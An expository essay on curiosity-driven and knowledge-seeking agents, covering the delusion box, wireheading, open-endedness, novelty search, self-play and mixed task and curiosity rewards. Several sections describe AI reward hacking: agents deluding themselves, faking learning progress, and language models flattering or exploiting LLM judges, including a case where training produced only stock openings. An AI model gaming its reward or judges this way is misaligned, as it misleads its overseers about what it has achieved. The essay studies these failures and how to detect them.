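The knowledge-seeking agent's utility is −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability it originally gave to the history h. In a world without chance, this is the combined probability of all the worlds that would have produced h, so the agent raises its score by ruling worlds out. Suppose a door hides one of eight equally likely things. If the agent looks behind the door, whatever it sees had a probability of 1/8, so it scores −1/8. If it instead programs the box to show it a palace, it knows in advance what it will see and rules out nothing, so it scores −1, the lowest possible score.

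In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says that, unlike rewards, "knowledge cannot be faked by manipulating the environment". The agent can't put new knowledge into the world, because it already knows whatever it would put there.

### Gaps in the argument

Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" supported by "arguments", not theorems with proofs. Their argument about knowledge covers only an agent that knows which world it is in when it chooses its actions, although its score still depends on what it would have believed without that knowledge. They expect an agent that has to learn about its world to eventually behave similarly. Orseau's *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011) gives this some support by proving that, for certain ways of weighting the future, the learning agent's policy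 eventually becomes as good as the best one.

No computer could run any of these agents exactly. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that a program can approximate the best knowledge-seeking policy as closely as desired if it runs long enough. A user can stop the program at any time and read its current answer, but can't tell whether it has run long enough for that answer to be good.

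The argument also assumes that nothing in the world happens by chance. Suppose the agent can roll a fair eight-sided die as well as look behind the door.

| What the agent looks at | Chance of predicting it | Score of the 2011 agent | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picture it chose for the box to show | 1 | −1 | 0 bits |
| One roll of the die | 1/8 | −1/8 | 0 bits |
| Whatever is behind the door | 1/8 | −1/8 | 3 bits |

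The 2011 agent gives the die the same value as the door. After one look, the door provides no new information, but a second roll would improve the agent's score to −1/64, so it could keep rolling forever. This is the noisy-TV problem again, and Orseau says in the interview that one could well call it self-delusion. A delusion box that could generate random numbers would also attract this agent.

Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) repaired the design in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* by having the agent maximise information gain. Its score rises only when it changes its beliefs about which world it is in, so it leaves the die alone. They show that the new agent doesn't treat noise as information and that it learns to predict the results even of actions it doesn't take. It also avoids inescapable traps. An agent that only wanted to predict its future perfectly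 might jump into such a trap, because every observation there would be the same.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested approximations of these agents in a maze of 100 squares. One square held a dispenser that gave a reward at random, three quarters of the time. In one version, the agents knew the layout and only had to find the dispenser. Agents that sought improbable observations stayed beside it, because its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. The agent that sought information gain had nothing left to learn, so it wandered off at random and explored only slightly more than they did. When the agents also had to learn the layout, the information-gain agent explored considerably more than the others. How much an agent explores therefore depends on what its designer left it uncertain about, as well as on its reward formula.

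Noise weakens only Ring and Orseau's finding that a knowledge-seeking agent would not use the delusion box. Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions* that their arguments about self-delusion still work when the agent's model of the world includes chance, so the reward-seeking, goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents would still use the box.

### Other goals that might resist the box

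Orseau isn't completely sure, but he thinks knowledge may be the only non-trivial goal an agent can't fake. Hibbard disagrees, and the disagreement depends partly on what counts as wireheading.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) observes that the delusion box matches the rat experiment exactly for a reward-seeking agent. An agent without a reward signal cannot tamper with one, so the match is not exact and wireheading has to be defined for it. Hibbard finds it natural to extend the term to any agent that deludes itself with the box. Under this definition, he argues, knowledge-seeking is not the only way to avoid wireheading.

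Hibbard's alternative has the agent build a model of the world from everything it has done and observed, then score the state of the world in that model. He cares whether his dogs are happy, and while they are out of sight he judges this from his belief that they are resting in the kitchen. A film doesn't mislead him about the real world because he knows it is make-believe. Such an agent would likewise know that it had programmed the box, so a pleasant picture from the box would not convince it that anything had improved.

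This fits the requirement that activity be objectively interesting, because the agent would care about what it was actually doing, not about a signal that marked it as interesting. But the designer would have to specify what to look for in a model that the agent hasn't learned yet. Hibbard suggests describing familiar things, such as particular people, their health or the level of pollution, but an interesting activity is much harder to describe. The proposal also requires an accurate model, because an agent that mistook a pistol for a hair dryer might shoot itself while trying to dry its hair. Hibbard supports the proposal with two worked examples, not with a proof for a broad class of agents.

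*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) identifies another way to cheat. An agent that is still learning what to value can steer the evidence towards a utility function that is easier to satisfy. For instance, if it learned what is interesting by watching people, it might arrange to meet only people who love counting blades of grass. Its picture of those people would be accurate, but it would have learned a standard of interest that is very easy to meet.

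### Learners that can surprise themselves

Orseau's explanation assumes that the agent immediately grasps everything that follows from its own actions, but real learners don't. For example, someone can enjoy putting together a jigsaw puzzle that she broke up herself.

Schmidhuber's design has a similar weakness, because the controller is rewarded when a separate model improves. With a delusion box, the controller could show the model one easy new pattern after another and collect a reward each time the model learned to compress it. The model would really be learning, but only about patterns the controller had made up, while the agent ignored the rest of the world.

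An agent could also exploit the way its designer measures progress. If she subtracts the agent's old score from its new one, the agent can gain by doing badly on the old test. If she rewards changes in either direction, the agent can forget a skill and relearn it, and receive a reward both times. Hou and colleagues estimate the old error with a second neural network, so an agent might look for situations where that network's estimate is too high.

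These possibilities follow from the formulas, but a particular system might never find them. There is much more experimental evidence about systems in which a separate language model judges the agent's work.

### Flattering a judge

A language model can rate how interesting a piece of work is, but its rating doesn't take into account what the agent has already learned. The agent can therefore submit something old or false that looks new, and Orseau's reason for thinking that knowledge can't be faked no longer applies.

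*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a language model's ratings of research ideas with what researchers later published. A different model proposed 200 ideas, half of them after looking up papers from before June 2023. Jiang scored each idea by the citations and publication venues of similar papers from the next thirty months. Among the ideas based on earlier papers, those that the first model rated as more novel tended to score lower (a rank correlation of −0.29). Among the others, the correlation was weaker and could have been due to chance.

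The overrated ideas were typically grand but vague. For example, the judge gave 8 out of 10 to a proposed game-theoretic framework for aligning groups of AI agents, but it matched no later paper. However, an original idea is less likely to resemble anything published soon afterwards, so the correlation doesn't prove that the judge was wrong about novelty. Jiang acknowledges that the scoring favours ideas that conform to later research.

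Other studies compared judges' verdicts with people's. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that language models rarely call a research idea "not novel" and look for novelty even where there is none. An agent rewarded by such a judge would therefore receive some reward for almost any idea. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that judges drift towards medium novelty even though their reasoning often resembles people's. It improved performance by 22% by reading a judgement from the model's internal activity during reasoning and basing the final answer on that judgement. Some of the error therefore arises when the model turns its reasoning into a verdict. This remedy requires access to the model's internals.

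A judge's mistakes become more serious when a system optimises against them. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, measured the damage using claims about machine-learning experiments, such as that changing one setting helps more when another is high. The results of these experiments were all available in tables, so they could check every claim, whereas most research ideas can't be checked this way.

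One language model repeatedly revised the harness, the instructions and steps that guide another model as it writes claims. When the target was a judge's rating for novelty and quality, the resulting harness raised the ratings for all three models that used it, on both sets of experiments. But the share of claims that were true fell by between 46% and 68%. This evidence comes from one harness produced by one search, so it doesn't establish how large the effect usually is.

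Another search, whose target was surprising claims that turned out to be true, had better results. Yang and Shi scored its harness by

R = Σ (T − π)

where T is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and π is the probability that a panel of other models gave the claim, after correction for the panel's general errors. A true claim that the panel thought 30% likely adds 0.7, and a false one subtracts 0.3. The harness had the model draft thirty claims and keep ten. With Claude Sonnet on one set of experiments, it raised R by 1.77 per run over asking for ten claims directly, and the share of true claims rose from 79% to 83%.

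This suggests that a designer can reward surprise more safely by also checking for truth. But the harness often kept the same claims in different runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain. When Yang and Shi measured surprise against Sonnet's own estimates and allowed for this repetition, the gain was no longer statistically significant. The claims may have surprised only the other models, which matters for an agent that is supposed to find its own activity interesting. An earlier version of their surprise score was also biased and made one method look better in several preregistered tests. That advantage disappeared when they corrected the score.

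Training a model directly on a judge's verdicts can have more extreme results. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the model stopped solving the problems and produced only openings such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge kept rewarding these openings even though it had a correct solution to compare with each answer.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) examined when such cheating begins. The experiments rewarded a model only through a judge and counted the wrong answers the judge accepted. One judge had a deliberate flaw that made it accept any answer the model failed to put in the required box. The model began to exploit this flaw at step 150 of 300, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In a run where the model had no initial tendency to leave answers unboxed, it did so only five times in 76,800 attempts and never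 learned to exploit the flaw. An interest-driven agent might be more likely to find a loophole like this because it is built to try unfamiliar things.

Researchers could identify the cheating in these training experiments because each problem had a correct answer. Nobody has a comparable standard for interest, so a designer may not notice when an agent fakes it.

### How faked interest shows

One warning sign is a rating that rises while a more reliable measure falls. A designer can look for this by including claims she can check in the agent's work. In Yang and Shi's experiment, the harness would have looked like an improvement to someone who saw only the ratings.

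An agent could also fake interest by repeating wording that the judge favours. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimiser that identified a judge's favoured keywords and put a stock introduction full of them before every explanation, which raised the score without adding meaning. The designer could catch this by having someone rewrite the work in plain words and asking the judge to rate it again.

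Scores can also be suspiciously uniform. The same paper reports that runs that exploited access to the answer key scored 100% on all six sets of tests, while honest runs scored between 35.3% and 88.9%. It would be similarly suspicious if an agent rated everything it did as extremely interesting.

The designer also has to keep checking the judge. In that paper, a judge agreed with people 80% of the time on the 15 cases used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54. Even a judge that passes a larger test may fail later, because an agent that learns to score well with it will produce work unlike anything in the test.

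An agent that has cut itself off from the world may stop reacting to it. Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe to cheat, so a designer might catch one by changing its surroundings and seeing whether it responds. This wouldn't work for a reward-seeking agent, which can falsify its reward and still observe everything else accurately. Ring and Orseau argue that if the world could alter a reward-seeking agent's code, the agent would, under some simplifying conditions, behave exactly like one whose only aim was to survive. It would have to stay alert to protect its false reward, so its alertness would not be evidence that its interest was genuine.

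## Keeping up a supply of interesting things to do

An agent that can't fake its interest needs things that are actually interesting, and it may run out of them. Rao doubted that a mind could produce novelty for itself, except perhaps by doing mathematics. An ideal reasoner would find nothing new even in mathematics, because it would already know everything that follows from its axioms. A mind with limited computing power has more left to discover, provided that something keeps giving it tasks it can learn from.

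### How much there is to learn

An agent that knows it is in one of 1,024 equally likely worlds, in which nothing happens by chance, has log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of uncertainty. If its first observation rules out half the worlds, the agent gains 1 bit. If the second leaves 64 of the remaining 512, it gains 3 more, and if the third leaves only one, it gains the last 6. Any other sequence of observations that identified the world would also total 10 bits, because the agent can't rule out the same world twice.

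Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), defines information gain as the agent's uncertainty before an observation minus its uncertainty afterwards. An agent can't lose more uncertainty than it started with. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) proves a version of this for worlds that involve chance, showing that the agent's expected gains over an endless life total no more than the entropy of its initial beliefs.

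If the worlds aren't equally likely, the limit depends on which one is real. Call the real world q and its initial probability w(q). In a world without chance, an observation that leaves a fraction f of the remaining probability brings a gain of log₂(1/f). Since q is never ruled out, these fractions can't multiply to less than w(q), so the agent can gain at most

−log₂ w(q)

bits in its whole life. A world that the agent thought had an even chance of being real can teach it 1 bit, and a world that it thought was a one-in-a-million possibility can teach it about 20.

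Theorists often imagine an agent that considers every world a computer program could generate and gives more probability to shorter programs. If the shortest program for a world is K bits long, that world gets a probability of roughly 2^−K, so the agent can learn roughly K bits from it. After that, the agent has in effect learned the program and has nothing left to learn.

The agent also stops making mistakes. If it answers yes-or-no questions about what will happen next and always picks the answer it thinks is more likely, each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining probability. An agent facing 1,024 equally likely worlds can therefore make at most ten mistakes. For the more general learner, *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives the number of errors as about the complexity of the sequence. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011)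 says that such a learner needs to see only a relatively short stretch of any deterministic computable sequence before it can predict the next item with high probability.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent whose curiosity fades for this reason. It usually pursues reward but sometimes goes on an "expedition" to learn about its world, and the chance of this shrinks towards zero as the expected information gain does. They prove that the agent will eventually almost stop exploring, because it started with a finite amount to learn, and that its reward will approach the best possible. That is a success for an agent that also pursues reward, but the knowledge-seeking agent that Orseau and colleagues designed pursues only information. It would be left with no reason to prefer one action to another, like the agent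 that wandered at random in Aslanides and colleagues' maze.

The limit for the real world may be enormous. A program that generated the position of every grain of sand would be very long, and an agent could spend longer than the lifetime of the sun learning it. But most of what it learned would have no more pattern than a page of random digits.

### Why a limited mind has more to learn

An ideal learner that knows the rules of chess also knows the best move in every position, but any other learner still has much to learn. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules of a game and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both short, but they produce a large network. Standard theories of information imply that this network contains hardly any more information than the rules and the algorithm,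 because a computation that follows fixed rules can't add any. Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity to measure the structure that these theories miss.

A mathematical theorem follows from the axioms, so an ideal reasoner learns nothing from the proof, but a mathematician may work on it for years. This makes mathematics a better candidate than most for an inexhaustible source of interest, since continuing takes more work but no new facts from outside.

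The order of the material also matters for a limited learner. Standard theories imply that the total information in two pieces of data is the same whichever comes first. But language models learn better from English text in its normal order than in reverse, as Finzi and colleagues point out, and much of cryptography depends on calculations that are easy in one direction and hard in the other. The order of a series of tasks may therefore determine whether a limited agent learns a great deal from them or almost nothing.

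A mind can also run out of interesting things to do because its memory is limited. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone reading increasingly difficult Wikipedia articles until her memory is full. She then forgets what a derivative is and can no longer follow the article on the chain rule. She still has plenty of articles left to read, but what she read earlier no longer helps her with them. They suggest that human technology has kept developing partly because people compress what they know into a form that their collective memory can hold.

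### Running out of art

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* raises a similar worry about very long lives, which Scott Alexander discusses in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. Superintelligent machines could make new art faster than anyone could look at it, but somebody who lived for a billion years might exhaust every possible kind of art. Bostrom isn't sure this would happen. He suggests that life may start to become less interesting early on, since a one-year-old learns more from a toy xylophone, relative to what she already knows, than an adult does from a philosophy lecture.

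One reply Bostrom considers is to improve people's minds so that they can appreciate art far beyond Shakespeare, but this only postpones the problem. Another is to change the criteria of interest slightly whenever the art runs out, so that people care about finer and finer distinctions. This would satisfy someone who only wanted to avoid feeling that she was cheating, but not a designer who wanted her agent's activity to be objectively interesting, because an agent that can redefine interest whenever it gets bored can never be wrong about what is interesting.

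A third reply is that some pleasures are renewable. Shakespeare might stop being interesting after a few decades of study, but a person's 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. This is probably true, and it may be a good reason not to fear a long life, but it is a point about enjoyment rather than interest.

Bostrom also compares a life without further growth to a "living kaleidoscope", which makes endless new patterns from fixed rules. Whether this would provide enough variety depends on the level of detail that matters, as with the chess player who makes different moves but always plays chess. Someone who understood how the kaleidoscope worked might find every new pattern dull.

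Alexander doubts that even sport would survive. Weightlifting is exciting partly because nobody fully understands talent or training. If a computer could predict exactly how much each person would lift after two years of the perfect regimen, the competition would be about who missed the fewest sessions. He prefers Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where utopia is suspended, and wonders whether people might go further and erase what they know, perhaps to live for a century as Napoleon. Forgetting would give a learner more to learn, so a designer who rewards learning progress should worry that an agent will wipe its memory and learn the same things again.

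The worry about running out of interesting things to do is strongest if interest is a kind of value, since there may be fewer worthwhile things than learnable ones. If anything a limited learner can still learn counts as interesting, finding the next suitable task is the more urgent problem.

### A definition of open-endedness

Hughes and colleagues offer a test of whether a system keeps producing things of interest. The system makes a series of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs, theorems or successive versions of an agent. An observer studies them in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over anything that happens by chance. The system is novel if

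for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

which means that something harder to predict is always still to come. It is learnable if

for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

which means that seeing more of the series always helps. It is open-ended for that observer if it is both. The following invented figures show a student's errors on a course of mathematics lessons that passes the test as far as the table goes.

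| Lessons she has studied | Error on lesson 20 | Error on lesson 30 | Error on lesson 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 25 | 35 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 15 | 5 | 15 | 25 |

The errors rise along each row because later lessons are less predictable, and decrease down each column because earlier lessons help with later ones. A television showing static fails because the errors stay level along each row once the observer has learned how random the static is. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels fails because the errors don't decrease down each column.

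Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but learn nothing from them, a student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aircraft might find nothing new in them. The designer of an interest-driven agent has to decide whether the observer is the agent or a person. An agent with a better memory than ours might still find its own work open-ended long after we had lost track of it.

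Hughes and colleagues' definition accounts for interest through the measure of error rather than directly, since an observer counts mistakes only about the features she thinks are useful to learn. So the designer still has to say what is interesting, and she can't revise her answer later because the measure has to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system. This rules out Bostrom's idea of changing the criteria when the art runs out.

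Taken literally, the definition is also very strict. A course would fail to meet it if one lesson taught nothing that helped with some later lesson. And since the conditions concern an endless series, nobody could confirm them by watching. Hughes and colleagues therefore also call a system finitely open-ended if it meets the conditions up to some time horizon.

### Searching for what is new

Most methods for supplying an agent with new tasks descend from evolutionary search, in which a program keeps a population of candidates, copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley changed what counts as best. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. In their harder maze, the obvious score, how close the robot gets to the exit before time runs out, could reward a robot for getting stuck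 in a dead end near the exit. It also penalized the first steps along the correct route, which led away from the exit.

Novelty search ignores the exit and rewards a robot for finishing somewhere unusual:

novelty = average distance to the k nearest finishing points of other robots

The search compares each robot's finishing point with those of the current population and an archive of earlier robots. If k is 3 and the nearest finishing points are 1, 2 and 3 metres away, the robot scores their average, 2. Once many robots have finished in a dead end, finishing there scores almost nothing, so the search favours robots that finish elsewhere. In 39 of 40 runs in the harder maze, it produced a robot that reached the exit. Rewarding closeness to the exit succeeded in 3 runs, and choosing robots at random succeeded in 4.

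Novelty search could find the exit because walls enclosed the maze. Inside them, a robot that bumps into things soon runs out of new places to finish, and only one that can steer will reach the rest. When Lehman and Stanley removed part of the outer wall, robots could keep finishing in new places by wandering further into empty space, and novelty search rarely found the exit. Lehman and Stanley also judged novelty by where each robot finished. If they had compared exact paths, a slight wobble would have counted as new.

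### Adding one task at a time

Schmidhuber's PowerPlay, from 2011, has the agent invent tasks and learn to solve them together. At each stage, it has a solver and a list of tasks that the solver can already do. It then searches through pairs, each consisting of a new task and a change to the solver, and tries the pairs that are quickest to find and check first. It accepts a pair if

1. the old solver can't do the new task,
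2. the changed solver can, and
3. the changed solver can still do every task on the list.

The system adds the task to its list, keeps the changed solver, and starts again. Doing all the old tasks faster or with less memory also counts as a new task, so the system has a reason to simplify what it has learned.

The third condition stops PowerPlay from earning credit by forgetting a skill and relearning it. But if it checks every old task once for each new one, it will have made about 500,000 checks by the time it has a thousand tasks. Schmidhuber proposes keeping track of which parts of the solver each task uses, so that a small change to the solver requires only a few checks.

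The preference for the simplest task is a more serious problem. The easiest thing a solver can't yet do may be to recite one more arbitrary string of digits, and there is always another string. Schmidhuber expects that at some point a general rule will be easier to add than another special case. That is plausible when the tasks have something in common, but the three conditions don't ensure that the tasks are worth doing. The first experiments used small neural networks on toy problems, so they offer little evidence either way.

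### Evolving the world along with the agent

In novelty search, the maze stays the same, but POET, which Rui Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, changes the environment as well as the agents. Its agents are simulated two-legged walkers, and its environments are obstacle courses with stumps, gaps and rough ground.

1. Start with one walker on nearly flat ground.
2. Train each walker on its own course.
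3. From time to time, copy a course whose walker is doing well and change it slightly, for instance by making the stumps taller.
4. Keep the new course only if a walker can get a middling score on it, between 50 and 300, and prefer courses unlike earlier ones.
5. Regularly try the walkers on each other's courses, and replace any walker that an outsider beats.

POET keeps at most twenty courses active and retires the oldest. Step 4 excludes courses that are impossible or already easy, and step 5 lets a walker benefit from skills that developed elsewhere. One walker on flat ground had settled into shuffling along on a bent knee. When POET moved it to a course with stumps, it had to learn to stand up. POET later moved the upright walker back to the flat course, where it did better than the shuffler. More practice on flat ground probably wouldn't have taught it to stand up, because the shuffler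 was already good enough that small changes made it worse.

Hughes and colleagues use POET, which makes new obstacle courses by slightly changing earlier ones, as an example of an open-ended system. The changes make the courses novel, and because each change is small, a course's ancestors are a good guide to what it will look like. POET's walkers eventually handled courses that training directly on them couldn't solve. But once the walkers can cross every terrain that stumps, gaps and roughness can produce, POET can't give them new challenges. Wang and colleagues addressed this in 2020 with a much more flexible way of describing terrain. In their tests, the number of new courses that POET created and then solved levelled off with the original terrain but was still rising with the new one when the runs ended.

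### Asking a language model what is interesting

A richer environment creates another problem, because most of the tasks it allows are pointless. In a game about gathering materials, an agent can learn to collect two pieces of wood, then three, then four, and make measurable progress each time. Jenny Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent this with OMNI (2023), which estimates the agent's learning progress on each task, then gives a language model a list of tasks the agent already does well and asks which of the others would be interesting. The agent practises mostly tasks that pass both tests. In a simplified survival game where many tasks were repetitive or far too hard, agents trained with OMNI learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents that relied on learning progress alone.

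OMNI chooses from a list of tasks that people have written, whereas OMNI-EPIC, by Maxence Faldor and colleagues (2024), generates its own. A language model is given similar earlier tasks as examples and describes a new one in words. It then writes the code for a simulated world where the task can be done, including a check for success. The system compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in its archive and discards it if a language model judges that it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, an agent trains on it. If the agent succeeds, the task joins the archive, and if it fails, the language model can propose an easier version. Programs can describe far more worlds than POET's few terrain settings can, so this supply of tasks should last much longer, although the physics simulator still limits what the worlds can contain.

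Hughes and colleagues are optimistic about this approach. They argue that language models have absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from their training text, so a model inside the system can stand in for the human observers outside it. It could then steer the search towards things that people would find both new and learnable. The weakness is that the quality of the supply depends on how well the model judges what is interesting, and a system that searches for tasks the model rates highly may find ones it has rated wrongly.

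### Models that set their own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, avoided judgements of interest altogether. They had one language model play two roles, a proposer that invents programming problems and a solver that attempts them. Each problem comes from a program, an input and the output that the program produces. Suppose the program reverses a word and removes its vowels, so that "garden" becomes "ndrg". The solver may have to

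- predict the output from the program and the input,
- find an input that would give the output "ndrg" ("grdn" would also be correct), or
- write the program, given some examples and a short description.

Training began with a single program that returns whatever it receives. At each step, the proposer sees a few earlier problems and tries to write a different one. Ordinary software runs the program to find the correct answer, rejects it if it crashes or uses forbidden functions, and runs it twice to check that it always gives the same result. The solver then attempts the problem several times. If it succeeds in a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer's reward is

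1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

The formula gives the highest reward to problems that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compares it with a reward that does peak in the middle, 1 − 2|s − 0.5|. If the solver makes eight attempts, the two rewards are as follows.

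| Correct attempts | Reward in *Absolute Zero* | Reward that peaks at half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

The middling reward lowered the model's final accuracy on validation problems by 2%. Another system, R-Zero, had used the same reward successfully, so Chae and colleagues suspect that R-Zero's success came from other parts of its design.

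Practising on problems it set itself raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model, already trained on code, from 40.2 to 50.4 on tests of coding and mathematics. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had collected. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had practised only on code. Larger models gained more. After 200 training steps, the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving on problems like those they had practised, while a 3-billion-parameter model seemed to level off. However, the model had already learned from a vast amount of human text and code before it began setting its own problems.

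Neither reward measures learning. A proposer could write the coin toss as a program that scrambles its input thoroughly and returns only 0 or 1. The program would pass the checks because it always gives the same output for the same input. The solver could only guess that output, but the proposer would still earn about half the maximum reward from *Absolute Zero*'s formula and nearly the maximum from the other.

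Chae and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to solve anything new. They gave the trained and original models several attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The trained model solved more problems with few attempts but slightly fewer with many, although the latter difference could have been due to chance. This suggests that training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They also argue formally that self-play can't reach solutions to which the original model assigns zero probability. In practice, a language model assigns a tiny probability to almost any text, so the argument matters mainly for solutions too improbable to turn up during training.

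The proposer's questions became harder over time, which the reward encourages. But the model's outputs, especially its solutions, became less varied, which leaves it fewer ways to find something new. The smaller model kept more variety when Chae and colleagues stopped training the proposer. They tested only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

Some successors tie the problems they generate to something outside the loop. Sundaram and colleagues' 2026 teacher model would get no reward for scrambled programs that don't help its student solve hard problems, but somebody has to keep supplying those hard problems.

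### Whether any system has kept going

Hughes and colleagues argue that AlphaGo passes their test for open-endedness because people who studied its games played better against it, yet its later versions could still beat them. But Go has a finite number of positions, so a program that reached perfect play would have nothing left to find. AdA had already begun to level off, and they estimate that with ten times more computing power it would almost certainly have stopped being open-ended. A larger network and more tasks both widened the range of tasks AdA could handle, so these changes would probably delay the plateau, not prevent it.

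In 2024, Hughes and colleagues also argued that language models weren't open-ended for any observer who could model their training data, because that data was fixed and the observer would eventually stop being surprised. The argument doesn't apply so easily to a model that generates new problems and learns from solving them, as in *Absolute Zero*. That doesn't show that such a model is open-ended, though, and *Absolute Zero*'s training runs were far too short to settle the question.

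The best examples of long-running open-endedness are still biological evolution and human culture. Both take place in large worlds and have many participants who keep changing each other's circumstances. Hughes and colleagues suggest giving artificial systems similar advantages by letting them learn alongside other agents, run experiments, or use the internet, which keeps growing as people add to it. An agent that depends on people for novelty doesn't need to produce its own, but its supply can run out if people stop adding to it.

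A plateau is the easiest failure to recognise, because the number of new things solved stops rising. Trivial variation is harder to spot, since that number may keep rising even when the agent is only collecting its hundredth piece of wood. An observer can detect it by trying to predict the agent's future tasks, because she will predict distant tasks about as well as the next one.

Both checks may miss drift. Hughes and colleagues warn that a system working on all of mathematics, or on all proteins, could end up producing obscure theorems or useless molecules. Its work might still be new, and each result might still help an observer understand the next. The error figures would show no problem, so someone would have to read the theorems to see that nobody had any reason to want them.

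## Combining interest with a fixed reward

Most working systems that reward interest also reward success at a task. For example, the curious agents that did well at Montezuma's Revenge were rewarded for both points and novelty. The designer has to decide how much weight to give interest, and whether to keep rewarding it once the agent has learned the task.

### How much interest should count

The usual reward is a sum:

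r = r_task + λ × r_interest

where λ is a weight that the designer chooses. At a weight of 0, the agent cares only about the task. As the weight grows, the task matters less and less.

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, use a simple world in which too high a weight ruins the agent's performance. An agent and a coin start at random places in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. The agent has 200 steps. Stepping on the coin pays 1 and ends the episode. Suppose the agent also receives λ for every new empty square it visits, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If it is next to the coin, it can take it immediately for 1. It can also detour through two new squares and take the coin two steps later, which is worth

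λ + 0.99λ + 0.99² × 1

This is more than 1 if λ is above 0.01. After the detour, the agent faces the same choice again, and the room has enough squares for it to keep delaying the coin until its time is nearly up. Badia and colleagues describe the policy that maximises the sum as avoiding the coin and visiting everything else. If the coin didn't end the episode, the agent could take it first and explore afterwards, so the two rewards would hardly conflict.

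At a weight of 0.001, the agent would go straight to the coin. But a weight that is too low fails when the task reward is hard to find. In the Atari game Pitfall!, one successful agent crossed 14 rooms before it earned its first points. An agent with a negligible bonus has almost no reason to cross the first room, so it may never find any points.

The right weight for curiosity also varies from task to task. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, compared agents on 61 Atari games. Across all the games, an agent that also received a curiosity bonus, from random network distillation, had a 0.49 probability of outscoring one trained on points alone, so the bonus made no consistent difference. It helped greatly in Montezuma's Revenge but hurt in James Bond. No weight that Chen and colleagues tried worked well in every game they tested,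 and the best weight for a game was hard to guess. James Bond is supposed to be easy to explore, so a low weight might be expected to suit it, but curious agents did better there with a high one.

Chen and colleagues' solution adjusts the weight of the curiosity bonus during training. It trains one policy on the task reward alone and another on the sum of the task reward and the bonus. When the second policy earns fewer points than the first, the system gives the task more weight. This raised the probability of beating an agent trained on points alone to 0.65. The probability of beating a simpler method, which steadily reduced the bonus, was 0.59. In most games the system moved from exploring to collecting points, but in Carnival it gave curiosity more weight near the end, and the score jumped. The gains were less consistent when the researchers replaced random network distillation with another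 curiosity reward, so the designer still has to choose a good measure of interest.

### Never Give Up and Agent57

The most thorough test of mixed rewards came from two DeepMind agents in 2020. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020) designed one of them, *Never Give Up*, to stay interested in familiar places that lead somewhere unexplored. Its bonus depends mainly on how different a situation is from those the agent has met in the current episode. The comparison starts afresh each episode, so a corridor the agent has seen a thousand times can earn the bonus again. A second factor, based on random network distillation, multiplies the bonus by up to 5 for situations that are new in the agent's whole training.

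A bonus that never fades will always distract the agent to some extent. Never Give Up therefore learns 32 policies in one neural network, with weights on the bonus from 0 to 0.3, and the experimenters judge it by the policy with a weight of 0. Sharing a network helps that policy learn from what the others find. The following table compares this method with a single policy that uses the bonus and with the same basic learner without a bonus.

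| Game | Human | No bonus | One curious policy | 32 policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitfall! | 6,500 | −3.5 | 9,400 | 8,400 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,800 | 2,300 | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| Private Eye | 69,600 | 32,500 | 60,600 | 100,000 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.9 | −9.4 | 19.6 |
| Beam Rider | 16,900 | 111,100 | 114,600 | 68,700 |

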